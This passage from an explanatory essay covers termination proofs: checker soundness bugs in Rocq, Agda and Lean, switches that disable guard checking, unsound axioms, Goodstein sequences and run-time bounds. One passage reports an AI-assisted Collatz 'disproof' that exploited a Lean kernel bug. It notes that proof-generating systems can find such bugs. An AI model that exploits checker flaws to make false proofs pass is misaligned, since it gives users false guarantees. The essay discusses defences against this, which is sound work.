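This run never ends, because f(1) leads back to f(1). Written as an equation, it is f(1) = f(1) + 1, which is a contradiction. The bug first appeared in version 8.20. Rocq (2026) lists the fix in the March 2026 notes for version 9.2.0.

Red Hat (2026) records another bug that version 9.2.0 fixed. A recursive function could pass itself to a second function, which then called it on a value that wasn't smaller. The guard checker detected this if the second function was an ordinary definition, but not if it was also recursive. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a third bug, which still affects 9.2.0. Earlier, Rocq (2025) announced that version 9.1 fixed "incorrect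 guard checking leading to inconsistencies."

The proof assistant Agda has had trouble with *sized types*, which attach a size to data and allow a recursive call if the size falls. The sizes include ∞, and Agda counts ∞ as smaller than itself. Rusu (2020) pointed out in *nontermination and Sized types* that this order isn't well-founded, because ∞, ∞, ∞, … descends forever. Andrew Pitts replied that Agda 2.6.1 still allowed users to prove that it was well-founded. Another message on the mailing list, *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False*, constructs a "natural number" of size ∞ that is its own successor. In *any known proof of ⊥ that does not syntactically use ∞ ?*, Cockx (2020) referred users to a public list of the known contradictions. Only one didn't obviously involve ∞, and he believed that the development version no longer had that problem.

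Lean's *kernel*, which makes the final check of every proof, has no guard checker. Tan and Forster explain that Lean instead translates recursive functions into built-in recursion rules for each data type. The kernel can still have other bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. The error let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited it. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers published a fix within an hour of his report.

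People who write ordinary proofs rarely stumble on such bugs, but a system that generates many proofs and keeps whichever one the checker accepts may be more likely to find them. A bad guess by a model can therefore sometimes produce a false guarantee. A second checker helps, and one called nanoda didn't have this Lean bug. But the release notice warns that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both checkers, and Kumar demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda. Another safeguard is checked evidence. The thesis *Termination Checking in Agda Core* develops, for a small version of Agda, a termination checker that also produces explicit evidence that its criterion holds.

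### Turning the check off

Proof assistants also let users skip the termination check, for example to experiment or to use a function that the checker wrongly rejects. In Rocq, the command `Unset Guard Checking` turns the check off for the definitions that follow. The setting `bypass_check(guard)`, shown in slides by Tan and Forster (2025), turns it off for a single definition. In their example, the function `boom` calls itself on the same input, and Rocq accepts `boom 0` as a proof of a contradiction.

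Agda has a similar marker, `TERMINATING`, which makes it accept a function as terminating without checking, though Agda's safe mode forbids the marker. Lean's keyword `partial` is less dangerous. It lets a function run without a termination proof, but hides the function's defining equation from the logic, so nobody can use an equation such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 in a proof. Lean also requires proof that the function's type contains at least one value, which rules out a function like `boom`.

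A gate for rewrites must reject proofs that use an unsafe switch. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, but it can't detect errors in the checker. It reported no assumptions for the false proofs that relied on the bugs OSV and Red Hat describe, because those proofs used neither axioms nor switches.

### Theories that prove false halting claims

Even a perfect checker can accept a false halting claim if the axioms are wrong. For example, suppose we extend Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for natural numbers, with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The extended theory proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic halts, although the search actually runs forever.

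T's proof can even use a rank. Suppose the search program goes through the numbers n = 0, 1, 2, … and stops at the first one that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. The proof then runs like this:

1. By the new axiom, some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1.
2. Let p be the smallest such number.
3. While the program runs, p − n is a natural number, and it falls by 1 in every round.
4. So the program stops when n reaches p.

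Each line follows from T's axioms, so a correct checker for T accepts the proof. But p exists only in nonstandard models of T, so the actual program never reaches p.

Trying to compute the rank would expose the problem, because finding p means running the same endless search. A gate could require the starting rank as an actual number and reject this proof if it doesn't receive one within a time limit.

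Asking for a definite bound also helps. If a program doesn't halt within a billion rounds, a finite calculation shows this, so a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic can't prove that it halts within that bound. To trust a proof that the program halts at some unspecified time, we must also assume that the theory is *Σ₁-sound*, which means that any program it proves to halt on a particular input does halt on that input.

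Nobody would choose T for a real checker, but people do add axioms to proof assistants, and an assumption that looks harmless, such as "this search always succeeds", can have the same effect. Listing the axioms makes such assumptions visible, though someone still has to judge whether they are true.

### What a tool can check

Some conditions for a sound proof depend largely on the code, which a tool can examine, but others depend on the world outside the code or on the tool itself.

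| Condition | What a tool can check | What people still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The rank falls in real arithmetic | No variable overflows, and rounding never stops the fall | The hardware calculates as specified |
| Every step finishes | Inner loops have ranks, and outside calls have time limits | The timer works and can interrupt the call |
| The proof covers every step | Every path in the code, including errors and restarts | The model includes everything users and other systems can do, and the scheduler is fair |
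| The right program runs | The code is identical to the approved copy | The compiler and the computer run it faithfully |
| The checker is sound | The proof uses no unsafe switches, and a second checker accepts it | No bug lets the proof pass both checkers |
| The theory is right about halting | Which axioms the proof uses | None of them leads to a false halting claim |

A tool may fail to settle some points in the middle column, since no program can find a rank for every inner loop that halts. It can prove some of the assumptions in the last column, but only by relying on other assumptions. For example, a proof that a compiler is correct needs a checker, and a proof that a theory is sound needs a stronger theory.

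## Runs that are finite but too long to matter

A termination proof guarantees only that a procedure finishes after some finite number of steps, which may be too many for anyone to wait for the result. A procedure that needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps halts, but at a billion billion steps per second it would take more than 10⁷⁴ years.

### Ranks that give no bound

A procedure whose rank is a natural number takes at most that many steps, but an infinite rank may give no limit. The program that sets q to an arbitrary value and then counts it down starts at rank ω, and its number of steps has no bound until it picks q. *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (Apt and Plotkin, 1986) shows that programs with such choices can need far larger ranks, including every ordinal whose order a program can compute, and many of these are larger than ε₀.

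Larger ranks can postpone the bound more than once. The Universe of Discourse's *The road to epsilon-zero* (2026) illustrates ω·2 + 1 with a programmer whose boss asked how long a bug fix would take. He didn't know, and he didn't know when he would know, but he promised to tell her within two days when the estimate would be ready. If a self-modifying agent has rank ω·r + s, its current version has at most s steps left, but up to r later versions may each have a new step limit of any size.

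*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) shows that expected running times can have the same problem. In a simplified version of its example, a user repeatedly presses a button, and each press ends the procedure with probability 1/2. If the user stops after n presses and the procedure is still running, it takes 4ⁿ more steps. The probability that it is still running is 1/2ⁿ, so these extra steps add 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the expected total. The expected total is finite for every n, but no single number bounds it for all n.

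### Goodstein sequences

These procedures run for a long time only if someone makes an unfortunate choice. A Goodstein sequence, which Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944, involves no choices. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 266 is 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 266 into a 39-digit number. The next step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1. The steps continue, with the base increasing by 1 each time, until the result is 0.

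The sequence from 3 is short. The last column of the table replaces the base with ω.

| Base | Term | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number 3 has the ordinal ω in base 3, where it is the base, and the ordinal 3 in base 4, where it is a single digit.

The ordinal is a rank. Replacing one base with the next leaves it unchanged, because ω takes the place of either base, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every Goodstein sequence therefore reaches 0, however fast its terms grow at first. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

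| Base | Term | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

We can work out its length by following the last digit. Suppose it is 0 in base b, as it is in base 5. The next term then ends in the digit b, and b more steps bring this digit down to 0, in base 2b + 1. From one zero to the next, the base plus 1 therefore doubles. The last digit is 0 in bases 5, 11, 23, 47 and so on. In base 23 the term is 2·23², and in base 402,653,183 it is the square of the base. After another 402,653,184 doublings the whole term is 0, and the base plus 1 is

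402,653,184·2^402653184 = 3·2^402653211.

The base started at 2 and rose by 1 at each step, so the sequence takes 3·2^402653211 − 3 steps. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, puts this number at about 6.9·10^121210694 and compares it with the number of elementary particles in the universe, which is below 10⁹⁰.

The terms rise for the first quarter of the run, stay level for the second, and then fall by 1 at each step. A computer that had calculated 10¹⁸ terms per second since the Big Bang would have produced only rising terms, and anyone reading its log would conclude that they would grow without bound.

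### What Peano arithmetic cannot prove

Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can prove this for any particular starting number. The same paper introduced the hydra game, which Peano arithmetic also can't prove always ends.

The ordinal ε₀ explains the difference. Every Goodstein sequence starts at an ordinal below ε₀, but no single ordinal below ε₀ is larger than all the starting points. The sequences from 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, for example, start at ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and ω^(ω^(ω^ω)). Peano arithmetic can rule out endless descent below any particular ordinal less than ε₀, which is enough for one sequence. The proof for all sequences rules out endless descent for every ordinal below ε₀ at once. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that this stronger principle proves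 Peano arithmetic consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove the principle.

That leaves open whether some other proof might avoid ordinals. Kirby and Paris ruled this out using nonstandard models, and Cichon did so by comparing how fast functions grow in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results* (1983).

Set theory proves Goodstein's theorem easily, but a stronger theory only moves the limit. Let T be any sound theory with enough arithmetic whose proofs a program can list. *On the existence of hidden machines in computational time hierarchies* (2020) describes a program much like the following program D, which does this on input n:

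1. It lists the first n proofs in T.
2. Whenever one of them proves that some program halts on every input, D runs that program on n.
3. It outputs a number larger than all the results.

Because T is sound, every program that D runs halts, so D halts on every input. But if T proved this, then for large enough n, D would run itself on n, and that run would start another, forever. So T can't prove that D always halts. If we add to T the assumption that every program T proves to halt does halt, the new theory proves that D always halts, but it can't prove that its own version of D does.

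A designer may still lose little, because some uncertified programs are fast and easy to repair. Suppose a program checks whether its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, loops forever if it does, and halts otherwise. The program always halts quickly, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this without proving its own consistency. The programmer can replace the endless loop with an instruction to halt, which doesn't change the program's behavior because no input triggers the loop.

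A more general repair works when a program takes at most g(n) steps on every input n and the theory proves that some program computes g(n) for every n. The programmer gives the original program g(n) units of fuel, as in a proof assistant. The fuel never runs out, so the results stay the same, and the theory can now prove that the program halts. The only programs that cannot be repaired are those whose running time exceeds every such g on some inputs. For Peano arithmetic, these include the program that computes Goodstein sequences, which nobody can run to the end even when the sequence starts at 4.

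### Bounds from controlled growth

A rank can drop from ω to an arbitrary number only if something outside the program chooses that number. *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* recovers a bound on the length of a run by limiting how fast the numbers can grow. Let the size of an ordinal be the largest number in its notation, so that ω²·2 + ω·7 + 3 has size 7. Suppose the size is at most 2ⁱ·n₀ after i steps, so the limit starts at n₀ and doubles with each step.

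*Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) notes that, for any given number, only finitely many ordinals below ω^ω have a size up to that number. The rank therefore has finitely many possible values after each step. All possible descending sequences form a tree in which every point has finitely many branches, and no path is endless because ordinals can't decrease forever. Such a tree is finite by Kőnig's lemma, so the length of its longest path limits the number of steps.

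This limit can still be enormous. *Complexity Bounds* gives an example with three natural numbers x, y and n. Every step doubles n. While x is positive, a step also lowers x by 1. When x is 0, a step lowers y by 1 and sets x to the old value of n. The loop ends when x and y are both 0, and its rank is ω·y + x. With x and n both starting at 1, the number of steps depends on y as follows:

| Starting value of y | Steps |
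|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,097,174 |
| 4 | More than 10^631000 |

The loop only counts down and doubles, but if it takes S steps for one value of y, it takes S + 1 + 2^S for the next. The number of steps therefore grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with y.

Logicians measure such growth with the *fast-growing hierarchy*, a sequence of functions indexed by ordinals. It starts with f₀(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the one before it n times, starting from n, which gives f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. At ω, the input determines which function to use, so f_ω(n) = fₙ(n). Next comes f_{ω+1}, which applies f_ω n times, and so on through the ordinals below ε₀. For n = 3, f₀, f₁ and f₂ give 4, 6 and 24, while f₃ gives 3·2^402653211, the number from the Goodstein sequence.

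The best-known function that grows about as fast as f_ω is the *Ackermann function*:

- a(0, n) = n + 1;
- a(m, 0) = a(m − 1, 1) if m is positive;
- a(m, n) = a(m − 1, a(m, n − 1)) if both are positive.

The value of a(2, n) is only 2n + 3, and a(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3. But a(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits. The function a(n, n) eventually outgrows every *primitive recursive* function, which is any function a program can compute using only basic arithmetic and loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin.

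The Ackermann function always halts, and the proof is easy because every call lowers the pair (m, n) in lexicographic order. But this pair only shows that no chain of nested calls is endless. To count all the steps, the rank has to include outer calls still waiting for an inner result. One way is to give the current call a(m, n) a weight of ω^m·(2n + 1) and every waiting call with first argument m a weight of ω^(m+1). The rank is the sum of the weights, with the largest powers first. For a(1, 1), it falls from ω·3 to ω·2, ω + 3, 5 and then 0. For all m and n, the ranks stay below ω^ω.

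The table shows how long a run can be if the size can at most double with each step.

| Ranks | Longest possible run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below ω | The starting rank | A counter |
| Below ω² | A tower of exponentials | The loop with x, y and n |
| Below ω^ω | About the Ackermann function | Computing a(m, n) |

Between the last two rows, each further power of ω raises the bound by about one level of the hierarchy. Some practical-looking problems need this much time. *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete* (2019) proves this for deciding whether two systems, each described by a certain kind of rewriting rule, behave alike.

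The hierarchy also gives a short proof of Kirby and Paris's theorem. Caicedo calculates the position at which each Goodstein sequence first reaches 0, counting the starting number as position 1. For a starting number of 2, it is f₁(3) − 2, for 4 it is f_ω(3) − 2, and for 16 it is f_{ω^ω}(3) − 2. As the starting numbers grow, the subscripts pass every ordinal below ε₀, and this position eventually outgrows every function in the hierarchy. Stanley Wainer had proved that if Peano arithmetic can prove that a program halts on every input, some function in the hierarchy eventually outgrows the function the program computes. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove that a program computing this position halts on every input, so it can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

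### Asking for a useful bound

Someone who needs an answer by a deadline can require more than an ordinal rank, and the simplest such requirement is that the rank be a natural number. A gate can then calculate the starting rank and block the procedure from running if that rank exceeds the budget.

A finite rank can still be too loose a bound on the number of steps to be useful. Turing's integer rank for his factorial routine starts at about 10²⁵ when n is 10, although the routine takes a few hundred steps at most. The gate would have to reject this routine, even though it finishes almost instantly, or require a tighter rank from its author.

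One can also require the bound to be polynomial in the size of the input, which is what practitioners mostly want, according to *Complexity Bounds*. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. But this requirement rejects many useful programs. A search for a schedule without conflicts may need exponential time in the worst case and still finish within seconds on the scheduling problems people actually have.

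*Resource types* can build such bounds into a program's types. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost published an influential system of this kind in 2003. In a simple version, each element of a list carries some units of credit, and every step uses one unit. Suppose a function joins two lists by copying the first, which takes one step per element. To join three lists, a program joins the first two and then joins the result to the third. It copies the first list twice and the second once, so each element needs two units of credit in the first list and one in the second. If those lists have p and q elements, the program takes 2p + q steps. The type checker can find these amounts of credit by solving linear inequalities, and it can reject a program that would use more credit than it has.

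Ordinal proofs are still useful to people who also set time limits. A limit of 20 rounds stops the drafting and editing agents that keep undoing each other's work, but only after they waste 20 rounds on every report. A developer who searches for a rank before the first run will fail to find one, and that failure leads them to the cycle. An ordinal proof rules out this kind of mistake even if it gives no number of steps.

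A proof assistant needs only a proof that a function halts, because a definition has to give a value for every input even if nobody ever calculates it. The length of a Goodstein sequence can therefore be defined there. An ordinal rank also suits an agent whose workload isn't known in advance, since the developer can't calculate a justified bound until the work arrives.

People who pay for computing time or wait for an answer need to know how long a task could take. If they can prove a tight bound, they know that the task will finish within it. Otherwise, they can set an external limit to protect their budget. A task that reaches this limit might never have finished, unless they have a proof of descent, which guarantees that it would finish under some higher limit. That higher limit may still be far more than they can afford.
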